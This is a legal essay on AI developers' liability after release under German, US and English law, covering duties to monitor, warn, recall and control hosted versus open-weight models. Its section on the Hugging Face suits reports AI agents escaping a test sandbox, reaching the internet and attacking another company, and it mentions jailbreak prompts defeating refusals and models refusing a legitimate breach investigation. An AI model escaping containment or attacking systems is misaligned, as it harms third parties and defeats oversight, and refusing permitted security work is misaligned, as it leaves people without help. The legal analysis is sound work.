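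Comparing new products with old ones can also help a company. Ibold accepts a distinction drawn by Hoyer, who proposed the profit limit on recalls. A new technology that lowers the risk is permitted if it is as useful as what it replaces, while one that raises the risk needs a correspondingly larger benefit. A medical system that makes more errors might be permitted if it offered patients a chance of a cure that they did not have before. Ibold considers the actual risk, not people's unease about technology they find hard to control. Kızılırmak also asks whether declining to use an AI system can breach the duty of care. He points out that if the law permits a risky use of AI, there may be harms for which nobody is liable.

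A developer clearly exceeds the permitted risk if it releases a model without running tests that any careful competitor would have run, or without doing anything about a serious danger that its tests revealed. Gless and Wohlers think a product that has passed a state approval procedure is normally a permitted risk, unless the maker had safety information that the authority lacked.

What the developer knew can also affect which offence it committed. A maker that knows its product is dangerous and sells it anyway may be acting with intent. Schiemann worries that, because AI makers always know their systems may fail in ways they cannot control, courts might convict them of intentional crimes when negligence would describe their fault better.

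A developer does not act wrongfully merely by breaking its own safety policy, for example by releasing a model that failed a test the policy required it to pass. Ibold treats even the voluntary codes of conduct in the draft AI Act as non-binding, and a policy that a company writes for itself has, if anything, less legal force. But the breach is strong evidence against the company, because the policy shows that it had recognised the danger and thought the precaution reasonable. Following the policy is weaker evidence in the company's favour, because a company cannot decide for itself how much risk the law permits.

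### Deliberate misuse by someone else

Suppose a man uses the Munich company's model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The release contributed to the death, but otherwise the case looks very different from the leather spray case. The man did not use the model as the company intended. The patient had never used it and so had no expectations about its safety. The model may not have had a defect, since a model that writes good software for honest programmers can often write it for criminals too.

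Above all, the man decided freely to commit a crime. The innkeeper whose guest drove home drunk was not a guarantor as long as the guest remained responsible for his own actions. A developer who knows only that some unidentified users will commit crimes seems to have an even better defence. In general, people may rely on others to obey the law.

That defence applies only if another person understands what he is doing. A developer who knowingly sells a faulty system to an unsuspecting business therefore cannot rely on it. Schiemann reports Schäfer's view that the developer can then be guilty of committing the offence through the business. A developer who trains and advertises a model for attacking computers also lacks this defence, because crime is the intended use. Releasing the model may itself make him an accomplice.

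The stronger argument for holding ordinary developers to a stricter standard than the innkeeper is that they can train a model to refuse certain requests and test whether it does, whereas the innkeeper could only refuse to serve his guest. A model may also have so many users, compared with an innkeeper's few dozen guests, that some are bound to misuse it. This argument is weaker because von Bar's railways were also bound to kill people and were still lawful.

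Whether that makes a developer liable depends on what the neglected precaution was for. A gun owner who breaks a rule requiring weapons to be locked away could hardly defend himself by saying that the thief acted freely, because the rule exists to keep guns from people like the thief. Ibold's requirement that the rule cover the danger that caused the harm leads to the same result for AI. The draft AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, for example, is meant to protect them from attacks by other people. If a binding rule or a recognised standard required a developer to stop its model from helping with attacks on hospitals, and the developer released the model without trying to do so, the patient's death would be the kind of harm the rule or standard was meant to prevent.

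This leaves room for a narrow duty. It can arise only if the developer neglected a precaution against this kind of misuse, and that precaution had some basis outside the developer's own promises. If the developer took the recognised precautions and a determined user got around them, both permitted risk and the user's free decision count in the developer's favour, and its position would be much the same as that of a kitchen knife manufacturer.

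### A careful release and a danger that appears later

Careful testing can miss a fault. Gless and Wohlers describe a lane-keeping assistant that learns to recognise the yellow-orange markings at roadworks. It does well in validation, on the test track and in trial drives on real roads. After release, accidents happen near roadworks because, in direct sunlight, the sensor mistakes patches on the asphalt for markings and the car swerves. The maker may not have been careless before the first reports arrived. German criminal lawyers disagree about whether it then has a duty to act under section 13.

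Those who keep to the strict version of prior dangerous conduct argue that releasing a model does not create the duty if the danger became apparent only afterwards. They say criminal law imposes a duty only on someone who carelessly created the danger, so they would treat the maker like the motorist who hit the drunk pedestrian through no proven fault of his own. Gless and Wohlers report the same objection from Swiss law. On this view, the maker might still owe compensation or be fined by a regulator, but managers who ignored the reports would not be guilty of bodily injury for failing to act.

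The leather spray court avoided this result by judging the danger in hindsight, and a court could do the same with a model. The model's tendency to give dangerous advice was already in its parameters on the day of release, just as the harmful substance was already in the can. But Hefendehl's objection to the judgment, that a duty can guide only people who can recognise the risk, would apply here too.

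Other scholars argue that the duty arises even if the release was lawful. Ibold names Frister and Dencker among those who require only that the earlier conduct was risky. Gless and Wohlers argue that a maker may remain responsible, to some extent, for a product it was allowed to release. In their view, the maker takes on a protective role towards consumers, who have to rely on it to respond to new dangers because only the maker has the necessary information and expertise.

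Ibold's own argument is that a maker of AI products uses its constitutional freedom to do research and business, and in return must see that others do not suffer for it. She draws a parallel with medicines, quoting the Aachen court in the Contergan case, which observed that every medicine has some unwanted side effects. A company that markets one therefore creates a source of danger along with the benefit, and must prevent the damage. The AI maker's responsibility continues after release, because that is when the product starts to make money. Ibold does not rely only on the modern statutes that require companies to recall dangerous products, because a statute can order a company to act without making anyone there criminally responsible for the injuries that follow if it doesn't. She therefore thinks the wider responsibility needs its own justification.

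For products, this second answer is more convincing. The usual objection, based on the case of the wounded attacker, does not apply to a patient who asks a chatbot about his medicine. The duty also does not punish a careful company for releasing the model. A more serious objection is that criminal offences must be clearly defined, since a manager needs to know when the duty begins.

Gless and Wohlers partly meet this concern. They allow the maker a fairly short period when the first signs of a problem have appeared but are too weak to call for an update or a recall. A maker that monitors its product carefully and responds properly stays within the permitted risk, and the public has to accept any harm in the meantime. In return, Gless and Wohlers expect the duties after release to grow until makers in effect have to keep their products up to date with current knowledge of risks for as long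 as the products last.

The managers' liability for a hosted model may not depend on this dispute. A company that knows its model gives dangerous advice and keeps the service running is still supplying that advice. Each new answer resembles a can sold after the crisis meeting, and the leather spray court treated those sales as harm by a positive act.

Ibold goes further and considers the distinction between acts and omissions unnecessary for product makers. Whether a programmer writes a faulty rule or a developer fails to test a rule that the system has learned for itself, the effect on other people and the care that the law requires are the same. This is persuasive while the company is still doing something with the product, but less so if it released the weights carefully and has done nothing since. In that case its only positive act was lawful, and under section 13 its managers can be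 guilty only if they were guarantors. Ibold agrees that a guarantor's duty needs its own justification.

### Control of the model

The other possible ground for the duty is control of a source of danger, which has the advantage of not requiring proof that the release was wrongful. A company that runs a model on its own servers has at least as much control over it as an owner has over a vicious dog.

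Ibold thinks that the makers of AI products keep such control after release, even more than the makers of ordinary goods do. The company chose the learning method and the training data, so the system's behaviour is not wholly unpredictable. It can learn from the system's logs what goes wrong in use, correct faults by updates, and send warnings to users through the product. Gless and Wohlers regard a software update as a special form of recall. Ibold concedes that makers know less about the risks of foundation models and of systems that go on learning in use, but she does not think this ends their control, because they can keep collecting information.

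All of these methods work only if the product stays connected to its maker, as an automated car or a hosted chatbot does. A developer that publishes its weights may receive no logs from the copies other people run, and it cannot update those copies or display a warning in them. The leather spray company, by contrast, could reach its dealers. If control is central to liability, as Kızılırmak holds, responsibility for a downloaded copy would tend to shift to whoever runs it.

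Some scholars have tried to justify a producer's duty without relying on physical control. According to Ibold, Brammsen bases it on settled expectations about who will deal with a product's dangers. Schünemann once argued that the duty lapses when the goods leave the producer's control, but he now regards producers of branded goods as protective guarantors because consumers trust them. Roxin also bases the duty on trust, since buyers in a modern economy usually cannot check whether a product is safe and must rely on the producer.

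This argument fits a chatbot that a well-known company offers to the public under its own name better than it fits published weights. Those who download weights are often businesses or specialists who can run their own tests, and patients who use a health app may not know whose model the app runs on. Trust also cannot explain a duty to people who never relied on the model, such as the patient in the hospital that the criminal attacked. If the criminal used a downloaded copy, the developer had no control over it either, so prior dangerous conduct is the only remaining ground for a duty. Because the criminal acted freely, such conduct will normally make the developer a guarantor only if the release itself was wrongful.

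## Duties to monitor, warn and recall in tort law

The Bundesgerichtshof hesitated to base the leather spray managers' criminal liability on tort law, but that concern does not arise when an injured person sues for compensation. The defendant is then the company, so it does not matter whether a particular manager was a guarantor. The tort duty also exists whether or not the original sale was wrongful, so courts need not answer the question about careful releases that most divides German criminal lawyers.

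### The German duty to monitor a product

Section 823 of the German Civil Code makes anyone who unlawfully and carelessly injures another person's body, health or property pay for the damage. From this rule the courts derived a duty for anyone who creates a source of danger to take reasonable precautions. For manufacturers, this includes a duty to monitor their products after sale. Brenner (2025), in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, finds no such monitoring duty in Germany's separate Product Liability Act, which makes manufacturers liable without fault, but thinks the negligence rule covers smart products as readily as other goods. He also thinks a company does not breach its duty merely by marketing a partly autonomous AI product. A claimant who can find no mistake before the release therefore has to look at what the company did afterward.

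A manufacturer must at least collect and evaluate the complaints it receives. Lawyers call this passive monitoring, though it takes some organisation, because a complaint sent to customer service has to reach someone who can judge it. The three reports of dangerous heart medication advice that the Munich company received fall under this duty. Brenner also counts data that the manufacturer has already collected as part of passive monitoring. On that view, a company that stores its chatbot's conversations could hardly argue that nobody had complained if its logs contained many dangerous answers, although data protection law limits how it may search them.

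Active monitoring means looking for dangers that nobody has reported. The Bundesgerichtshof described it in 1981 in two cases about fungicides. Apple growers had sprayed their trees against scab, but the fungus had become resistant. The court expected manufacturers to follow scientific developments in their field, including the international literature, and to warn growers when a product stopped working, since growers who trusted it would not buy an effective one.

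AI models can fail in a similar way. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the refusals may work at release but fail six months later because somebody has published a prompt that gets around them. As with the fungicide, the product itself has not changed. Under the 1981 reasoning, the developer should follow such publications and tell customers who rely on the refusals, such as a school that offers the chatbot to its pupils. The parallel is weaker when a criminal uses the model to attack a stranger, because a warning to customers would not protect the victim.

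How much a company must monitor its models depends on what it can reasonably do. Brenner asks whether each monitoring method, such as watching social media, is suitable, necessary and reasonable. Courts would expect less of a student who publishes a small model for free than of a large laboratory, which could presumably employ people to try new attacks on its models every week.

### Dangers that come from other firms' additions

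In 1986 the Bundesgerichtshof held that a manufacturer's duty to monitor its product can extend to dangers that arise when people combine it with another company's product. A young man had died when his Honda motorcycle, which a previous owner had fitted with another company's handlebar fairing, became unstable at high speed. The court also applied the duty to Honda's German distribution company, which could matter to the German subsidiaries of American and Chinese AI developers.

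The court limited manufacturers' responsibility for accessories that customers attach. A manufacturer has to check accessories that its product needs in order to work, and those for which it has provided fittings, such as drilled holes. For accessories that are merely in common use, it has to investigate once it has a concrete reason to suspect danger.

A developer that publishes weights together with fine-tuning scripts, and invites others to adapt the model, is in effect like a manufacturer that drills holes in its product for accessories. If the Munich company also advertised the small firm's medical version, it would have to examine that version. If it only published the weights, and the small firm used ordinary public tools, the Munich company's duty would begin with the first credible report of danger. It would then have to find out whether its model and the extra training are dangerous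 together and, if they are, warn users.

The comparison fits fine-tuning less well, because changing the model's parameters is closer to rebuilding a motorcycle's engine than to adding a fairing. The Honda ruling fits better where a business leaves the model unchanged and adds its own instructions, documents or tools. Brenner applies the ruling to third-party software that connects to a smart product through an interface, even though the maker has no influence over that software. He does not extend it to open systems where the danger comes from a fault in one of the connected products. On that approach, an error in the app business's own database of medicines would remain the app business's responsibility.

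### From warning to recall

A manufacturer that has found a danger must normally warn people first. Where health is at stake, a serious suspicion of danger is enough to require a warning. The warning must reach the people at risk and tell them enough to protect themselves.

In a 2008 case about nursing beds, the Bundesgerichtshof held that whether a manufacturer owes more than a warning depends on what is needed to avert the danger. A care insurance fund had supplied electrically adjustable beds to people cared for at home, and the beds turned out to pose a risk of fire and of trapping patients in the side rails. The manufacturer told its customers about the problem and offered to sell them parts to fix it. The insurer had the beds refitted, sued for the cost and lost. The court explained that tort law protects people from injury but does not entitle a buyer to a better product at the manufacturer's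 expense. It also noted that the insurer knew about the danger and had its own duty to supply safe beds.

The court said a manufacturer may have to do more than warn if even a clear warning does not enable users to judge the danger and adjust their behavior, or if users understand the warning but are likely to ignore it and so endanger third parties.

Once the Munich company has told an app business that the model recommends dangerous doses, the app business is in much the same position as the insurer. It is a professional customer with duties to its own patients, and it can stop using the model, so the developer would not normally owe it a free repaired version. A warning would not be enough for a patient who uses the developer's own chatbot. A notice that some answers about doses are wrong would not tell him which ones, so the developer would have to correct the model or block questions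 about doses. A warning would also not be enough if the app business kept the popular but dangerous version running after receiving it. The developer would then have to do whatever else was in its power to protect the patients.

Brenner applies the same test to software updates, considering how far users depend on the maker and how much influence the maker still has. The test favours a duty to update, because an update reaches a connected product at little cost, while a recall of nursing beds means sending out technicians. He finds no fixed period after which the monitoring duty ends, but thinks a duty to recall weakens over time into a duty to warn.

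In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union was more generous to patients whose pacemakers had an unusually high risk of failure. It held the manufacturer liable for the cost of replacing the pacemakers if an operation was necessary. The nursing-bed ruling is the better guide for AI models, because a business can stop using a model more easily than a patient can stop using an implanted pacemaker.

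### Warnings and recalls after sale in the United States

American tort law comes mostly from state courts, not all of which recognise duties after sale. The usual reference point is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Courts can adopt or reject its rules.

Under § 10, a seller is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. Four conditions must all be met. The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm. The people who need the warning must be identifiable, and it must be reasonable to assume that they are unaware of the risk. The warning must be able to reach them, and they must be able to act on it. The risk must be great enough to justify the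 burden of warning them.

A developer that provides its model through customer accounts will meet the middle conditions almost automatically. It can email every customer or show a notice on the screen, and customers can stop using the model for the risky task. Because the burden of warning is small, any dispute will mainly be about what the developer knew and how serious the risk was. The developer may not know the patients who use a health app that calls the model through an API, but it knows the business that runs the app and can warn it. The developer faces a greater legal risk from continuing to supply the model, because a court can then judge its conduct without relying on the special rules about past sales.

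The conditions of § 10 are much harder to meet when a developer has published its weights, because the developer often cannot identify who has downloaded the model or passed on copies. It could still post a warning on the download page, and a court might accept that the page's visitors form an identifiable group. But a business that downloaded the file a year ago has little reason to return to the page, and its patients have no reason to visit it. A developer that keeps no record of its users will therefore tend to have a lighter duty than one that does, which gives developers an incentive not to keep records.

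The Restatement is also less demanding about monitoring than German law. According to its commentary, most duties to warn arise when new information comes to a seller's attention, and constant monitoring of products in use is usually too burdensome to require. The commentary makes an exception for prescription drugs and medical devices, whose makers have a continuing duty to test and monitor. An American court that accepted Ibold's comparison of foundation models to medicines could require active monitoring of those models too.

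The duty to recall under § 11 is narrower still. A seller is liable only if it fails to act reasonably in carrying out a recall that the government specifically ordered under a statute or regulation, or that the seller chose to undertake. A developer that learns of a deadly fault in a published model but is under no recall order may therefore warn people and leave the file online without breaching this duty. If it announces that it will withdraw the model and then forgets the copies on a second website, it can be liable for the resulting harm.

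In 1993 the Supreme Court of Kansas explained why courts are reluctant to impose a duty to recall. In a case about a farm cultivator whose raised wing had fallen on a farmer, it required manufacturers to warn owners they could readily identify about a life-threatening defect that dated from the time of manufacture. It refused to require recalls because it considered them a matter for legislatures and specialised agencies. The leather spray court, by contrast, did not let the company leave the decision about a recall to the authorities.

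### Whether a model is a product

These American rules apply to products, and courts have often not treated information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check them. But it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A chatbot that wrongly tells a man he can safely mix two medicines resembles both the book and the failed software.

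The most influential ruling on chatbots so far concerns a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Tech Justice Law sued on behalf of his mother, Megan Garcia, in autumn 2024, and its *Ensuring AI Safety* calls the suit the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the suit go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The parties settled in early 2026, before trial.

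It is unclear how the ruling applies to the chatbot's wrong answer about medicines. The answer resembles the mushroom book because it consists of words. Unlike the book, however, it had no human author, and the fault lies in how the company trained and tested the model. A claimant should therefore argue that the defect is in the training, the missing tests or the lack of a block on questions about doses, and use the answer's words as evidence of it.

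The same judge let the claim against Google proceed partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app, its language model. Under the Restatement, the maker of a component that is not itself defective is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. A developer that publishes weights and has no contact with the app business would usually not be liable under this rule, but one whose engineers helped adapt the model for patients could be.

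In *Behind the Curtain* (2026), VandeHei and Allen write that chatbots are "being treated as products, not speech". They also think AI companies probably cannot use Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own system. They expect the companies' public warnings about AI to become evidence that the harm was foreseeable. This could discourage companies from speaking openly about risks, but a clear and specific warning also helps the defendant in a failure-to-warn claim.

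Higher courts have not settled the point, and a pending suit by the state of Florida over ChatGPT may raise it again. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Congress could settle the question by statute. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that the bill would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, and argues that it would set back American AI and the economy.

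### English law and the duty to control

The English rule that protected the police officers on the icy road gives manufacturers little protection, because they put the dangerous product on the market. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), a wheel came off a car. The company knew about earlier cases and had told its dealers but not the owners. The judge held that it should have done more, up to recalling the cars. An English court could reason in the same way about an AI developer that tells its business partners about a fault but not the public.

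A second exception applies to people who control whoever does the damage. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers in charge of seven young offenders on an island went to bed and left them unsupervised, and the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers had control over the boys and damage to boats was the obvious result of an escape from an island. The duty would not have lasted indefinitely after the escape.

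### The suits over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into the computers of the hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released the model involved. The lawsuits that followed are mainly about control.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first of the two suits in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the complaint's account. OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability without the filters that stop released models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to have no internet access apart from an internal copy of a software tool. They turned the tool into a message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took control of the tool a month later. OpenAI shut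 it down on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face using leaked credentials and a malicious dataset.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing another company's systems or causing somebody to access them. LASST has to attribute that knowledge to people, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports its claim that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, though a claimant must still prove the rest of its case. LASST does not ask for damages. It sued under the state's unfair competition law, which requires that LASST itself was injured, and says that its staff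 lost dozens of working hours explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Those lost hours are a weak basis for a suit about another company's computers. LASST's founder says it went ahead because Hugging Face had not sued.

California's attorney general does not face this problem, because the state can sue on the public's behalf. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It claims that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. For several weeks, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.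 Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit". It says California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and it points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

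California's complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how well it contained its models. In California, a company that advertises safeguards and then leaves them out may be liable for the deception itself, whereas German criminal law would treat a broken safety policy only as evidence of carelessness.

The two complaints mostly describe positive acts, such as running the tests without filters and restarting them after the shutdown. The failure to notice the escape is an omission, but *Dorset Yacht* suggests why it could still lead to liability. OpenAI had chosen to confine these agents, could switch them off, and knew what they were able to do. A judgment against OpenAI would therefore do a lot to clarify the care that laboratories owe while they control a model. It would do much less to clarify the duties of a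 developer whose weights strangers downloaded a year earlier, because that developer gave up the control on which this duty depends.

### Liability without any breach of duty

Under all the duties described so far, the victim gets no compensation if the company took reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if careful use of AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes an alternative that American courts already apply to activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out, such as blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste. Whoever engages in such an "ultrahazardous" activity must pay for the resulting harm, whatever precautions they took.

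Porcaro thinks advanced AI fits this description because developers themselves say their models are getting better at hacking and that guardrails will always be imperfect. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from working out what careful AI research looks like. It would also give companies a financial reason to develop better safeguards.

This would greatly simplify the question of omissions. A claimant would have to prove that the activity caused the harm, but it would no longer matter whether or when the company should have warned anyone or withdrawn the model. A court would still have to decide who was carrying on the activity. Porcaro suggests holding the provider that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable. That works for a hosted model, but it would leave out a developer that only publishes weights, unless courts treated publication itself as the dangerous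 activity.

Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm, meaning injuries and damage to property, while the agents at Hugging Face took data. He thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack has physical consequences. A harder objection is that American courts usually exclude activities in common use, which is why driving is not ultrahazardous although it kills many people. Using a chatbot for everyday tasks is now about as ordinary as driving. The proposal is therefore more plausible for tests of a model's hacking ability, which few companies carry out, than for AI in general.

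Strict liability might also discourage useful releases, because a company would pay for the harm its model does but could not collect payment for most of the good. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that the law professor Paul Ohm proposed a middle course in testimony to the Senate. He recommended strict liability for AI developers and deployers where a cyber incident leads to serious physical injury or death. Data theft would stay under ordinary rules, although he also floated giving victims of AI hacking a right to sue under the federal computer crime law. His proposal avoids the objection about physical harm and reserves strict liability for the worst cases.

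### The senators' bill

Ohm testified at the hearing on 30 September 2026, while two senators were preparing the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on AI agents that hack. Its sponsors are Republican Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, and Democrat Chris Murphy. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had introduced the bill, but LaCasse described it a day later as planned.

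A proposed US bill on liability for AI agents would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, according to a Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An agent's operator would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage. A developer would face both if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. The federal and state attorneys general could enforce these rules.

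The clause on developers addresses a gap that Ohm described. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports his warning that hacking laws may fail because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Under the bill, a prosecutor could rely on missing safeguards instead. But a developer could then commit a crime without intending harm or even knowing of the danger, so much would depend on what "reasonable" means. If a company runs the model on its own servers, reasonable safeguards could include monitoring and a way to shut agents down. Safeguards for published weights would have to be part of the model itself, and anyone who downloads it can remove them. The terms, as 葉 describes them, do not settle whether a developer that publishes weights with safeguards has met its duty or should not have published them at all.

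Other proposals are less developed. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This could help people who never used a model and so could not have received a warning. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators are debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A regulator could then check a developer's precautions before anyone was hurt. At the September hearing, most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more worried about falling behind China, so his bill's chances are uncertain even within his own party.

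## What a developer can still do after release: hosted models and downloadable weights

Nobody has a legal duty to do the impossible. Weber (2021), in *Unechte Unterlassungsdelikte in der Fallbearbeitung*, gives the example of a person who cannot swim. He need not jump into the water to save someone who is drowning, but he must call the lifeguard. Distance and missing equipment also excuse people. Hefendehl's *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 1)* gives the examples of a person in Freiburg, who cannot rescue a man who falls into the Rhine in Mannheim, and a non-swimmer who has no lifebelt to throw. The law requires the most effective measure that the person can actually take, so a strong swimmer may have to do more than phone for help.

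If the managers of an AI company are guarantors, their duty after release depends on what they can still do about the model. They can do nearly everything they could before release if the model is hosted, but they mostly have to rely on other people if the weights are published.

### While the model stays on the provider's servers

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. Monitoring doesn't prevent harm by itself, but without it the provider often wouldn't know that it needs to intervene. Even with monitoring, the provider sees only part of what happens. For example, it can see that a health app sent a question about a dose of heart medication, but not whether a patient took that dose.

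The quickest remedy is usually a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. The Munich company could block questions about doses within hours, for every user at once. Filters miss questions phrased in unusual ways, and they also block people with good reasons to ask. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform wanted to investigate with AI, but the leading American models refused to help. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A block on questions about doses is much less of a problem, because people can ask a pharmacist.

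Suspending a customer's account can prevent a good deal of harm if they are deliberately misusing the model, at least until they open another account, but it does nothing about a fault that affects everybody.

An update corrects the model itself and reaches every user at the same time. But retraining and testing can take weeks, and the new version may have faults of its own. Going back to an earlier version is faster but helps only if that version did not have the fault.

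Shutting the service down prevents all further harm from it, including harm that nobody has noticed yet. In the leather spray case, the cost of a recall did not excuse the managers, but no milder measure would have reached the cans in the shops. If a filter would prevent the same injuries, the law would be unlikely to require a company to switch off a service that millions of people use for other things. If the filter fails and patients are still being hospitalized, the company must take stronger measures.

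Taking some measure against misuse does not by itself fulfil the duty. University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* discusses Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. For weeks, users had it turn public photos into revealing images of the people in them, including minors. The computer scientist Steffen Herbold doubted that restricting access to paying users was enough while the safeguards were easy to get round. Paying users could still give the same instructions, so the restriction mainly reduced the number of people who could misuse the model.

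None of these measures undoes an answer that somebody has already received. A patient who was wrongly told yesterday that he could combine two medicines may still take them tonight. But the provider can message him through his account.

### After the weights are public

Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can no longer change their copies. Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face on 28 August 2026. The model's page there, *GLM-5.3*, has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, along with three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which are compressed to need less memory. Far fewer people may have a copy, because one firm can download the same files many times, but Z.ai cannot tell from the count who they are.

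The developer can still warn people, but how many it can reach depends partly on the model's size. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the most compressed version of the model takes up 217 gigabytes and the full version about 1,500. He thinks it suits hosting companies and firms with their own computing clusters, not a programmer's own computer. If he is right, warning a fairly small number of businesses might protect many of the people who use the model. A model that runs on a laptop may have thousands of operators whom nobody can identify.

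The developer can also publish a corrected version. This helps people who want a safe model if they hear about it and install it, but criminals who prefer the old version will keep using it. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat that work on the new one, and some will choose not to.

A developer can stop new downloads from its own page by removing the file, and a hosting platform can remove copies that others have uploaded. Neither step affects copies already on people's computers, which they can upload to another site. Some archives make it difficult to remove even the developer's own upload. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn researchers that long-term archives may store a model permanently, and advise them to consider whether an archive has a takedown procedure.

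A licence gives the developer a legal claim against people who break its conditions, though it will not deter someone who is already planning a crime. The licence for GLM-5.3 lets people use, change and sell the model. Unusually, it also requires a company whose group has a turnover of more than ten billion dollars in twelve months to pass a security review by Z.ai before offering the model to others as a service. Cornelißen notes that this makes no practical difference to smaller businesses. Such a clause could give a developer some influence over the hosts with the most users. It could also require hosts to install safety updates, but the developer would have to include that condition before release, since it cannot easily impose new terms on people who already have the model.

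Finally, the developer can try to trace the models that others have made from its own. It can put an identifying mark into the weights, or compare a suspicious model with its own to see whether one descends from the other. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that people can defeat such techniques with some effort, but think they make anonymous misuse harder. Tracing doesn't stop harm directly, but it shows the developer whom to warn and which copies to report to a platform. Tse and colleagues also suggest using abuse of comparable hosted models to infer how people may be misusing downloaded ones. A company that both hosts a model and releases its weights is well placed to do this. If it found a fault in its chat service, it could hardly claim not to know about the same fault in the weights.

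All of these measures need the cooperation of whoever has the copy. They can prevent much of the harm from ordinary use but very little intentional harm. In ordinary use, the business deploying the model usually wants to avoid harm too, as when a health app's owner does not want to injure its patients.

### The moment at which German prosecutors would judge the safeguards

The study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues shows how the form of release can affect criminal liability. Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and uses it to produce realistic images of child sexual abuse. The developer built state-of-the-art safeguards into the model but has no connection to the downloaded copy. The researchers then varied the scenario, for example by putting the model into an app, weakening the safeguards or adding a ban on such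 images to the terms of use.

Two public prosecutors from Bavaria's central office for cybercrime and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios in separate groups. Their first answers differed in places, and they settled the differences in joint meetings with the computer scientists. The replication package for the study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues contains both groups' answers and the agreed ones.

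The user commits the main offence. The developer, or the person legally responsible for the company, may be guilty of aiding it by giving the user access to a model that can produce the images. The offence requires intent, so carelessness is not enough. If the safeguards are state of the art and reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a charge of aiding is unlikely. If they are missing or out of date, a court may infer that the developer knew of the risk and accepted it.

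A downloadable model's safeguards must be state of the art when the user obtains the model, but a hosted model's safeguards must be state of the art at every request, because the provider could have improved them in the meantime.

The rule for downloads applies as of the date of each download, not the date of publication. Suppose a developer publishes a well-protected model in March, and by September everyone in the field knows how to get round its safeguards. The developer is not to blame for a copy downloaded in March, but if the file is still on its page in September, it is supplying a poorly protected model to everyone who downloads it then. A developer of open weights can therefore do at least one thing on its own after release, which is to stop distributing the old file.

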